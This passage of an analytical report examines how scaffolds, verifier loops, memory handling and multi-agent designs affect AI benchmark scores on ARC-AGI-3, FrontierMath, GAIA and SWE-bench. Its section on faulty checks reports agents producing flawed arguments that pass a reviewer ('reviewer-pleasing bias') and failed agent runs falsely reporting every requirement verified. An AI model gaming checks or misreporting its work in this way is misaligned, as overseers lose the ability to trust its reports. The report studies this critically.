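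Their Olympiad baseline is demanding because each model generated 32 proofs per problem and chose one for human grading. The loop therefore did better than extensive plain sampling. The budgets were not equal, however, and Huang and Yang did not state how many times they ran their procedure on each problem. They published the proofs but reported no independent marks for them. They give the result as 85.7%, which would be 36 of the Olympiad's 42 marks, although five problems out of six is 83.3%. Their first solutions to two of the problems relied on hints about the method, but the pipeline later solved both without hints, using more computation. The pipeline failed on the sixth problem with all three models.

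The university competition provides better evidence because MathArena, an independent evaluation project, ran the published code on problems that appeared after the code's release. The loop's score of 94.5% would have placed third among 434 human contestants, while Gemini 2.5 Pro alone would have placed 92nd. Some of that difference may still come from the extra computation rather than the checking.

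Google's system combines outside checks with model judgement. Coordinating agents divide a problem into lines of work and have other agents search the literature, write code or attempt proofs. Code must pass its tests and satisfy a reviewer. Each line of work ends in a written report, and several reviewing agents check the report's logic, references and code. The report is final only when all of them approve.

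Epoch AI ran the FrontierMath test itself, and the developers did not see the problems. The co-mathematician solved 23 of 48 (48%), including three that no earlier system had solved, and set a record as of May 2026. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's 19% came from Epoch AI's standard scaffold, which limits tokens. The co-mathematician had its own tools, up to 48 hours per problem and no token limit, so the 29-point difference mixes the effects of reviewing, tools and budget.

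The evidence that reviewing itself helped comes from individual cases. On one combinatorics problem, reviewers found several logical errors, which the system then corrected. In another project, a reviewer found a gap in a proof about finite groups. The loop had not managed to fix the proof on its own, but the mathematician Marc Lackenby read the objection, saw how to fill the gap, and so settled an open question.

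Land's system generates up to 29 candidates and does not revise them. The candidates come from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, which work from text, from images or by writing programs. Three GPT-5.2 judges read all the candidates with their reasoning, and each ranks two answers. The system adds up the rankings and submits the top two, since the benchmark allows two guesses. ARC Prize verified the 72.9% on tasks that Land had not seen.

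Land also published a breakdown for the public tasks, which contain 167 test cases. At least one candidate was right in 144 of them, and the system solved 128. A vote for the two most common answers would have solved 120, so most of the system's successes needed only varied candidates and a vote. Judging added the other eight for 13% of the cost, including one that the judges solved by combining parts of several wrong candidates.

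In one of those cases, twelve candidates agreed on one wrong answer and eight on another, but the judges picked the only correct candidate. In a puzzle about flowing water, however, most candidates ignored walls that had not appeared in the examples, and the judges rejected the few that handled them correctly. In total, the judges missed a correct candidate in 17 cases. An earlier judge that scored each candidate's logic did not work well, because a candidate can explain every example coherently and still have inferred the wrong rule.

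Land also tried using one call to write hints for the next, but dropped this because the candidates became too alike. He did not compare revision with independent candidates at equal cost, and each reported score comes from a single run. Since the system cost about 20 times as much per task as GPT-5.2 alone, a fairer baseline would spend the same amount on repeated GPT-5.2 attempts and a vote among them.

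### Can a model correct itself without outside feedback?

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, criticise the answer and then answer again. GPT-4's score on 200 grade-school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Rewording the request for criticism did not raise scores either.

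Earlier studies had reported large improvements, and Huang and colleagues traced several of them to the experimental design. Some experimenters had used the correct answers to stop the loop as soon as the model got a question right. With this rule, GPT-4 rose to 97.5% on the maths problems, and GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options per question. Random guessing among the remaining options, with two more tries after each wrong first answer, would fix half of GPT-3.5's errors and raise its score to 87.9%. Eliminating wrong options could therefore explain nearly all of its apparent self-correction on this test.

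Another comparison was misleading because the first prompt was poor. On a task of writing text from a list of concepts, self-correction had appeared to raise the score from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% without self-correction and 75.1% with it. They also compared voting with a method in which copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's answers. With nine responses per maths problem, mutual criticism scored 83.0% and a simple vote scored 88.2%.

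Whether a round of revision raises a score depends on how many answers it fixes and how many it breaks. If a model is right with probability p, breaks a share b of its right answers and fixes a share c of its wrong ones, the score changes by

(1 − p)c − pb

At GPT-4's starting score of 95.5%, the fix rate has to be 21 times the break rate to leave the score unchanged. At 35%, it only has to be a little over half the break rate. A strong model therefore has more correct answers to lose when it is asked to reconsider. Its remaining errors may also be harder to correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* reports Li's finding that weaker models fixed a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones did.

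Newer tests show that the title of the 2023 paper is too general. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models without tools or outside feedback. The largest gains came on Boolean satisfiability, the task of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, where a solution is hard to find but easy to check. Revision removed about two-thirds of the errors on average, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6% without changing any right answer to a wrong one.

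Gains elsewhere were smaller and less reliable. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of all answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. On an expert-level exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, so a fifth of its answers changed for a net gain of 1.2 points. Self-correction helped more on BBEH subtasks whose answers two other models had rated easier to check. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that, past some point, longer self-correction by small models was associated with lower accuracy.

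Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with voting over an equal number of fresh attempts, so their gains could partly reflect the extra calls. Their results still suggest why a proof pipeline can succeed where a simple request to reconsider fails. Each step of a proof gives the grader something specific to check. Huang and Yang's loop also stops revising a proof that passes, whereas simple self-correction returns whatever the last revision produced. A right answer therefore survives in their loop unless the grader wrongly rejects it.

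### Satisfying a faulty check

A model's answer can adapt to the verifier during a run even though the model's weights do not change. Each rejection reveals which flaws the verifier detected. If the model removes only those flaws, the answer becomes more likely to pass without becoming right. Wrong answers in later rounds may therefore pass more often than wrong first drafts. In the earlier calculation, if their acceptance rate rises from 10% to 30%, the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 69% to 43%, unless revision also produces more right answers.

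Zheng and colleagues observed this in Google's system and call it "reviewer-pleasing bias". When an agent could not repair a flawed argument, it and the reviewer sometimes settled on a version that was still wrong but whose error the reviewer no longer found. The researchers say this was relatively rare and that people also find such arguments hard to untangle. They use "death spiral" for other runs, in which the agents never agreed and repeated rejections led to increasingly invented reasoning. A limit on rounds stops the spiral but does not prevent a false agreement, which ends the loop as if it had succeeded.

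Outside checks can have the same problem when they are incomplete. Suppose a function that averages a list crashes when the list is empty, and the project's rules require a clear error message in that case. If the loop's only test checks that the crash is gone, a patch that returns zero passes. The model may also have written the test, with the same misunderstanding that produced the patch. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 45 failed runs of one agent and found that 35 had ended with a report saying that every requirement had been verified.

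A false acceptance raises the benchmark score only if the grader makes the same mistake. If the benchmark runs separate tests or compares the result with a known answer, it counts the false acceptance as a failure. The success rate measured by the system's own checks is then too high, but the benchmark score is not. The score does rise when the loop and the grader use the same incomplete tests, when the same model verifies and grades, or when human graders accept a polished but flawed argument. It also rises when the loop has access to the grader's verdicts, as in the CommonSenseQA experiment.

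The three pipelines differ in how vulnerable their scores are to persuasive but false arguments. FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-2 compare final answers with known solutions, so such an argument earns no credit. Proofs have no answer key, and a loop that revises a proof until the model checking it stops objecting could produce one that also misleads human readers. MathArena's independent test of Huang and Yang's pipeline therefore deserves more weight than their own Olympiad result.

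## What do tools, memory and context handling add?

Tools give a model outside information throughout a task, not only when a verifier checks the answer. They can supply facts the model never learned, calculate exactly, and show what an action did. Their output also fills the context window, so on a long task the scaffold has to select which information to keep there. On ARC-AGI-3, the puzzle-game benchmark where GPT-6 Astra's score depended heavily on the scaffold, changing how the scaffold handled past context nearly tripled another model's score.

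### Facts, calculation and feedback

Search tools and file readers give the model facts, and they help most when the answer depends on something it could not have learned in training, such as the contents of a particular source file.

A code tool lets a model calculate exactly. A model that works out a route through a maze in words can misplace a wall without detecting the error, while a program can search the routes systematically. ARC Prize, the non-profit behind ARC-AGI-3, ran GPT-6 Astra in a scaffold called PRO-LONG, which includes a sandbox (an isolated space for running programs). In a maze-like game with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a navigation program. It then added combat rules, a model of the patrols' movements, and a script that compared its predictions with what happened.

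The last script provided feedback. If the model misunderstands the rules, its program will find an exact solution to the wrong problem, and only a comparison with the real game can reveal the mistake. ARC Prize gives no score for the PRO-LONG run. It treats the run as a result for the model and its tools together, because the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter.

### Designing tools for a model

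The same tool can help or hurt a model depending on its interface. Programmers prefer a good editor to a bare command line, and Yang and colleagues built SWE-agent in 2024 on the idea that a model might also benefit from a suitable interface. A shell command can fill the context window with thousands of lines, and a careless edit can break a file without warning. SWE-agent's viewer therefore showed at most 100 lines at a time, its search command returned a short list of matches, and its editor refused any change that introduced a syntax error.

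GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% of the 300 bug reports in SWE-bench Lite with these commands and 11.0% with an ordinary shell. Yang and colleagues then changed one feature at a time. The score fell to 15.0% without the syntax check and to 12.7% when the viewer showed whole files. With a search command that stepped through matches one by one, the model scored 12.0%, lower than the 15.7% it scored with no special search command, because it tended to work through every match. Three points on this benchmark are nine tasks, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

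OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024) gives a wider range for GPT-4 on the same benchmark. The model scored 2.7% in an early scaffold that retrieved files and pasted them into the prompt, and 28.3% in CodeR, which divides the work among several agents. This tenfold difference combines the effects of tools, feedback, planning and extra calls to the model. The comparison is also dated, since later models score far higher on similar tasks with only a command line.

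### What the model can still see later

SWE-agent also shortened its history by reducing all but the last five tool outputs to a single line each, while keeping the model's earlier thoughts and actions. It scored 18.0% this way and 15.0% with the full history. In software work, old output is often safe to drop because the model can open the file again. In a game, the model may be unable to return to an earlier position, so if it loses an observation, it may have to repeat the moves that produced it.

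Scaffolds have several ways to carry information through a long run:

| Method | What remains available | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling truncation | The most recent messages, word for word | Early discoveries disappear |
| Visible notes | Whatever the model wrote in its replies | The model may not write down what it later needs |
| Retained reasoning | The model's earlier private reasoning | The history contains more text |
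| Compaction | A summary of older context | The summary may omit an important detail |
| External log | A full record outside the context window | The model may not look up the right part |

Private reasoning is the text a reasoning model produces before its reply. Developers usually hide it from users, and a scaffold can return it to the model at the next step or discard it.

An external log can greatly reduce the number of tokens an agent uses. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a scaffold that records each move in a file. The agent reads the file and writes its next plan to another file, and the scaffold executes the plan. According to the company, the PRO-LONG research behind this design found that retrieving only the relevant parts of a log used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than two specialised scaffolds with similar scores.

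### The games and the score

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper, describes a benchmark of 135 purpose-made games: 25 public, 55 semi-private for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private for a competition. Each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and takes one action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. The player gets no instructions about the controls or the goal. In the public game cd82, for example, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to work out that the aim is to reproduce a pattern in the corner.

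Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them completed. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones, so a player who forgets those ideas is at a disadvantage.

The score rewards players who finish levels in few actions. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the model took,

```
level score = (h / a)²,  at most 1.15
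game score  = sum of (level number × level score) / sum of level numbers
```

Unfinished levels score zero. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline to complete a level gets a quarter of the credit for it. Suppose a game has five levels and a model completes three, matching the baseline on the first two and taking twice as many actions on the third. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25)/15, or 25%. The game score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so finishing four of five levels can earn at most 10/15. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

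Under ARC Prize's scoring guide, thinking and tool calls do not count as actions. A model can therefore simulate a hundred moves in a program without losing credit, as long as it makes few moves in the game. A model that forgets what it has tried loses credit when it repeats experiments, because each one counts as an action. ARC Prize also stops a run that has used five times the human baseline of actions on a level, so a forgetful model may never finish the level.

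ARC Prize changed the ARC-AGI-3 scoring scale soon after launch, so scores from March do not belong in the same series as later ones. On 14 April 2026, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), it changed the baseline from the second-best human on each level to the median human and raised the cap on a level's score from 1.0 to 1.15. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the old baseline gave too much weight to a single lucky run. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the launch scores as 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 0.25% for Opus 4.6. The revised paper puts Opus ahead, with 0.50% to Gemini's 0.40%.

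### The July scaffold and its memory

ARC Prize deliberately kept its official scaffold plain and gave the model no tools. In the system prompt, ARC Prize told the model that it was playing a game and should win, asked for an action, and said that its whole reply would remain visible on the next turn. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official leaderboard with this set-up, although it had completed commercial video games in other scaffolds.

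OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the difficulty to how the scaffold handled the model's history. After each action, the scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning. Sol could see its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to interpret the game again on every turn. SWE-agent had done nearly the opposite, keeping the thoughts and dropping old observations.

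The scaffold also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history could hold at most 42 grids, and it covered fewer actions when an action produced an animation of several frames. In one public game, the human baseline for level six is about 50 actions. Even a model that matched that baseline would have had the start of the level deleted from its history before finishing it.

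OpenAI rebuilt the test with its Responses API, the interface developers use to call its models. It turned on retained reasoning and used compaction instead of deleting old messages. Both settings are standard in OpenAI's own products, and OpenAI trains its models to work with them. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and its output tokens fell to about a sixth of the earlier number. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

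The squared score makes the gain look larger than the change in play. If Sol had completed the same levels in both scaffolds, taking 41% fewer actions on each would have raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3%. But Sol also completed more levels with OpenAI's settings, including all six in a game where no leading model on ARC Prize's leaderboard had got past the first.

The comparison used the same model and games, and a larger allowance of output text cannot explain the higher score, because Sol wrote less. But OpenAI reports only the combined effect of the two settings, so the effect of each is unknown. OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome, because its model had scored badly.

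Sol's 7.8% does not belong in this comparison because it comes from the semi-private games. Of the 30.5-point difference between 7.8% and 38.3%, 25 points come from the scaffold and 5.5 from the different set of games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which, like the 7.8%, comes from ARC Prize's official test. Because the two results differ in model, scaffold and task set, they cannot show which model plays better.

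OpenAI's experiment also casts doubt on earlier explanations of low scores. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays by the two models, which had scored below 0.5%. It found that the models often noticed what an action did without working out the rule behind it, mistook a new game for a familiar one, or completed a level without learning from it. In one game, GPT-5.5 identified a mirror effect but kept considering Tetris, Frogger and Pong instead of acting on it. A model that has to reconstruct its understanding on every turn might well make these mistakes.

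Some failures in those replays had causes other than forgetting. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of another game with a mistaken idea of what clicking did. It kept that idea in the second level, where the idea no longer worked, and better memory would have preserved the error.

### GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds

By September 2026, ARC Prize was testing with two scaffolds. Its Standard scaffold gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses context features supplied by the model's developer, which for GPT-6 Astra means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize published these results for the semi-private games, where reasoning effort is the setting that controls how much private reasoning the model does:

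| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 | 61.5 |

The often-quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best results in each scaffold, at different levels of reasoning effort. The difference is 35.9 points when both run at maximum effort and 80.5 points when both run at low effort. The scaffold's effect on Astra's score therefore depends on reasoning effort, even on one benchmark. Effort changed the score by as much as 45 points in the Standard scaffold but hardly mattered in the Provider Adapter.

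Astra did worse in the Standard scaffold with low reasoning effort than with none. This may be because a model without private reasoning has to think in its visible reply, which the scaffold preserves. A little private reasoning might then replace useful notes with thoughts that are lost. ARC Prize does not test this explanation, and it runs each configuration only once, so chance could also contribute to the difference. Chance could also contribute to the two-point spread between most of the Provider Adapter results.

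At every level of effort, the higher-scoring run also cost less. Across the 167 combinations of game and effort that Astra solved in both scaffolds, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens and took a little over a quarter of the time. Money was not tightly limited in either scaffold, since all twelve runs exceeded the $10,000 cap per run in ARC Prize's testing policy.

Astra made up for much of the Standard scaffold's limited memory by inventing a shorthand for its notes. A single line recorded the turn number, its position, the direction it faced and whether it was carrying anything. It listed planned moves in the same style. A score in this scaffold therefore depends partly on how well a model takes notes, because they are all it keeps from earlier turns.

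The clearest change to ARC Prize's testing between July and September was the addition of a second scaffold. In late July, ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* did not distinguish between scaffolds when explaining its results. By September, the *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* listed the Standard scaffold and the Provider Adapter as separate conditions. The Standard scaffold resembles the July one in carrying forward the model's visible replies. But ARC Prize's description of it does not mention the 175,000-character limit, so it is unclear whether Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7% come from exactly the same software.

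### General memory and help with one game

Retained reasoning and compaction contain no information about ARC-AGI-3. Other scaffolds do, so a high score with them partly reflects their designers' work. ARC Prize itself released an extreme example, a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves but cannot solve a new game.

ARC Prize also hired researchers to build scaffolds around three public games, then ran the scaffolds on the full public set, which the researchers had not had access to. With a scaffold from a team at Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87, compared with 0.0% without it. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0.0% with and without the scaffold.

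The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that scaffolds do well on games their designers have seen and fail on unfamiliar ones. The Decoder likewise describes the 97.1% as the result on a known game. But TR87 is not among the three games that the paper names as the basis for the scaffolds. By the paper's account, then, the Duke scaffold helped on one game outside its original set and not on another. This uneven result is weak evidence that hand-made scaffolds never transfer. The 97.1% score does show that Opus 4.6 could read the grid and use the controls, since otherwise no scaffold could have raised its score that high.

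A similar approach has since worked in a competition on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize (2026) awarded its first milestone prize to a small open model that treats each game as a programming problem and writes and runs Python as it plays, a method ARC Prize compares to the Duke scaffold. A scaffold can contain both general abilities, such as running code, and game-specific information, such as a stored hint about the goal of one game.

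NVIDIA reports that its agent system AVO raised Claude Opus 5 "from a 30% model baseline to 100%". The 100% covers only the 25 public games, on which AVO completed all 183 levels in 6,624 actions. The 30% is ARC Prize's official result, listed in its *Claude Opus 5* (2026) as 30.16% at high effort. NVIDIA used a different effort setting and cautions that the difference between the two scores does not measure AVO's contribution.

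AVO has some claim to be general, because NVIDIA first used it to speed up programs for graphics chips and gave it no rules or goals for the games. It adds a persistent memory and a supervisor that redirects the agent when progress stalls. However, its game interface borrows from VISTA, an earlier system for ARC-AGI-3 that had already completed the same 183 levels with Opus 5 in 7,542 actions. AVO needed about 12% fewer actions, but the systems differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of memory.

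The public games are also a poor substitute for the hidden ones, even if designers have not studied them. ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of which are harder. It describes the public games as easier in the paper, but in its testing policy it describes them as harder than the semi-private set and expects lower scores on them. With the official scaffold, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the official leaderboard, which fits the paper's description.

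### Production settings or a common scaffold?

OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings developers use in their products. It trained its models to work with their past reasoning available, which is the default in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex. A low score without that reasoning may therefore be a poor guide to how well the model will work for users of those products. OpenAI also says its models have scored too low on other public benchmarks for the same reason.

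ARC Prize wants to compare models from different developers under the same conditions. If each developer supplies its own way of managing context, a higher score could come from better software around the model. ARC Prize also cannot inspect the reasoning that OpenAI's system preserves between turns. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark and co-founded ARC Prize, has also argued that a generally intelligent system should be able to handle a new task without special preparation, as ordinary people do.

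After OpenAI published its results, Chollet replied, as The Decoder reports, by ruling out scaffolds made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He conceded that different settings for different developers could make comparisons less fair, but considered this acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

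Chollet's distinction seems sensible, and ARC Prize's aim of testing people and AI systems by the same procedure supports it. Human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so a scaffold that erases a model's reasoning after every move puts it at a disadvantage they didn't have. A code sandbox gives the model a tool that the human players lacked. A comparison with people should therefore let the model keep its reasoning, and results with a sandbox need a separate label.

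The July scaffold contained a prompt, a loop and a rule for deleting history, so it did not test the model alone, even though the paper describes official testing as done without a harness. Testing every model with the same scaffold also cannot remove all preparation for a particular benchmark, because some of it may happen in training. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Anthropic could have trained the model on similar puzzles, though there is no evidence that it used the hidden games.

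The Standard scaffold is still the better of ARC Prize's two conditions for comparing developers. Astra's 99.9% should not be compared with Opus 5's 30.16%, because Opus 5 did not have the Provider Adapter. The closest available comparison uses Astra's 54.8% at high effort in the Standard scaffold, which reduces its lead from about 70 points to about 25. This comparison still assumes that "high" means roughly the same for both developers and that the official scaffold did not change materially after July.

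## Does dividing the work among several agents help?

A scaffold can also keep a context window from filling up by giving part of the work to another agent. In a multi-agent system, the scaffold runs several agents, each with its own instructions and often its own history. The agents commonly use the same model, so the only difference between a planner and a programmer may be the prompt.

### What passes between the agents

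An agent knows only what the scaffold puts in its context window, so the structure of the system determines who knows what. Four structures are common:

| Structure | What passes between the parts | In the bug-fixing case |
|---|---|---|
| Planner, then executor | A written plan, once | One call plans the repair and an agent with tools carries it out |
| Planner, actor and rater | A plan, an attempted answer and a verdict, in repeated rounds | The rater rejects a patch and the planner revises the plan |
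| Lead agent with subagents | Instructions to the subagents and reports back | A subagent finds every use of a function and sends back a list |
| Parallel workers | Finished results, which another call or a fixed rule merges | Three agents investigate three suspect files |

Products often mix these structures. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code as a simple loop whose main agent can start subagents to search the code or plan the next steps.

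### Triframe, step by step

METR built its Triframe scaffold for o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Triframe divides up the choice of each action instead of the task itself. Suppose the system has just reproduced the crash in the bug report. The next step then goes as follows:

1. An adviser suggests a strategy, such as finding out how an empty list reaches the function.
2. Several actors work in parallel, and each proposes an action. One might propose a search for the function's callers, another an immediate edit.
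3. Several raters, also in parallel, compare all the proposed actions.
4. The scaffold executes only the action with the highest rating. The result informs the next step, which again begins with the adviser.

The rejected proposals never touch the files, so the actors cannot overwrite one another's edits. But the raters judge the actions before seeing their results, so they lack the outside evidence that a test run provides. The extra calls also use up the token budget. With three actors and two raters, for example, each action takes six calls to the model, while ReAct needs one. With the same token budget, Triframe can usually take fewer actions than ReAct, so its choices have to be good enough to make up for that.

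### Separate contexts and lost information

A subagent can read 200,000 tokens of source code and return a 500-token report, which leaves the lead agent's context window almost empty. Agents working in parallel can investigate several possibilities at once and finish sooner. An agent that evaluates another's work without seeing its reasoning may also detect mistakes that the first agent would miss.

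The short report is also the main weakness of this arrangement. If the subagent leaves out that another function relies on the faulty behaviour, the lead agent may approve a patch that breaks that function. Mistakes can also spread from one agent to the next, as they do in a prompt chain, and subagents may repeat one another's searches.

Agents may also need instructions for working together. *The Influence of Scaffolds on Coordination Scaling Laws in LLM Agents* reports that in a cooperative cooking game, larger models cooperated better than smaller ones when the scaffold explained how to collaborate. Without that explanation, the models struggled, and larger ones no longer consistently did better.

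Larger teams use more tokens. In the web development tasks of *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, but the total, which determines the bill, kept rising as the team grew.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, express the loss of information mathematically. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context of a single agent, and M the messages that a multi-agent system derives from C. The mutual information I measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and

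I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

An agent with the full context C could write the same messages M itself and then do whatever their recipient would have done. The best possible use of C is therefore at least as good as the best possible use of M.

Real models do not make the best possible use of a long context, as Tran and Kiela acknowledge. A system that filters out distracting text may therefore beat a single agent given the full context. The inequality also assumes that the messages contain nothing from outside C. A subagent that opens a new file adds information, although a single agent with enough budget could open it too.

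Tran and Kiela tested the prediction on questions that require several linked facts, using four models without tools. They compared a single call with five multi-agent designs, including sequential workers, parallel subtasks and debate. Every system had the same budget of reasoning tokens. With 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, the single call averaged 29.0% and debate 37.0%. With 500 tokens, the single call averaged 39.0% and debate 38.0%. At every budget above the smallest, the single call was either the best system or statistically indistinguishable from the best.

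Even here, the budgets were not perfectly equal. In a single call, Gemini used far fewer visible reasoning tokens than the requested limit, and splitting the work into several calls produced more. With a 500-token budget on one of the two question sets, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.0% alone and 66.0% with either sequential workers or debate. The six-point gain may come from the extra reasoning rather than from dividing the work.

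### Tasks that split and tasks that do not

Agent loops offer more to divide than a single question does. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran 260 configurations, made up of five structures, six benchmarks and up to nine models, the strongest of which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compared a single agent with independent workers, a centralised team under a lead agent, a decentralised team whose members debate, and a hybrid of the last two. These are average success rates for three of the five structures:

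| Benchmark | Tasks per configuration | Single agent | Independent workers | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 50–100 | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 50–100 | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 50–100 | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 50–100 | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 20 | 52% | 44% | 51% |
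| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 20 | 34% | 35% | 28% |

The largest relative gain Kim and colleagues report is 80.8%, and the largest relative loss is 70.0%. These correspond to a gain of 28 percentage points for the centralised team on Finance Agent and a loss of 40 points for the independent workers on PlanCraft.

The transcripts suggest why the two benchmarks differ so much. For a question about a merger, one agent can study the news and regulation, another the company's filings, and a third the effect on its operations. They can work in parallel, and the lead agent combines their findings. In PlanCraft, a single agent can look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three steps. The centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, but only the third agent's work was necessary.

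The poor results for independent workers do not count against parallel sampling in general, because the scaffold in this design joined the workers' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. Kim and colleagues report that independent workers amplified errors 17.2 times and the centralised team 4.4 times. These factors estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, not the increase in wrong answers. Across all six benchmarks, independent workers failed 63% of tasks, compared with 53% for a single agent.

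Kim and colleagues propose that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. PlanCraft and SWE-bench Verified fit this rule, but on Workbench a decentralised team raised the score from 62.9% to 66.4%. SWE-bench Verified is also weak evidence, because with 20 tasks the uncertainty for each configuration is typically about 20 points either way. Kim and colleagues' statistical model explains 37% of the variation in held-out configurations. A simpler version that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so the detailed measures of coordination add little. The full model picks the best structure for 87% of held-out configurations, though these come from the same six benchmarks used to fit it.

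It is unclear whether the single agent had the same budget as the teams. Kim and colleagues equalised the maximum number of iterations and state that every system had the same budget of reasoning tokens, averaging 4,800 per trial. But they report 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for the single agent and 21.5 for the centralised team. Since the two had almost the same overall success rate, these figures imply that the centralised team used about three times as many tokens. Both figures are also inconsistent with an average of 4,800 tokens, at which a success rate of 46.6% would give about 0.1 successes per 1,000 tokens.

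Part of the gain on Finance Agent may therefore come from a larger token budget. Extra tokens cannot explain the losses on PlanCraft, but the limit on iterations might. Each agent in a team got fewer iterations than the single agent did, which matters most when one agent must carry out a series of dependent steps.

### The GAIA comparison

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, the independent researcher Jason Starace tested newer models. He pre-registered the study, publishing his hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require web browsing, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Starace used 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions. He ran each of five models in three scaffolds, with three attempts per question and the models' private reasoning turned off. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished.

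The first scaffold was ReAct. The second had a planner, an actor that used tools and submitted an answer, and a rater that accepted the answer or sent it back with a reason. Starace first called this scaffold "triframe-style" but renamed it because Triframe votes on individual actions. In the third, a planner without tools wrote a plan, and an executor received it in a fresh prompt.

Most of the unfinished runs had one cause. Anthropic's web-fetching tool returned an error code that its own software library could not read, which spoiled 314 runs of the two structured scaffolds. Starace therefore analysed the results both with these runs counted as wrong and without them. Where two Level 2 scores appear below, the first counts the spoiled runs as wrong and the second excludes them:

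| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Planner, then executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 42.6% / 50.7% | 22.5% / 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 62.0% / 74.4% | 59.7% / 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 69.8% / 83.7% | 65.5% / 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

The largest spread within one model was 28 points, for Opus 4.7 at Level 2 with the spoiled runs excluded. With those runs counted as wrong, it was 14. Excluding them amounts to assuming that Opus would have done as well on the spoiled questions as on the rest, and counting them as wrong amounts to assuming that it would have failed them all. The error occurred after compaction removed earlier web addresses from the history, so it probably affected long runs on difficult questions more often. If so, the true spread lies between the two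 figures.

Starace's first hypothesis was that the choice of scaffold would change at least one model's Level 1 score by 10 points or more. Haiku's score varied by 23 points, or 25 excluding the spoiled runs, so the hypothesis held.

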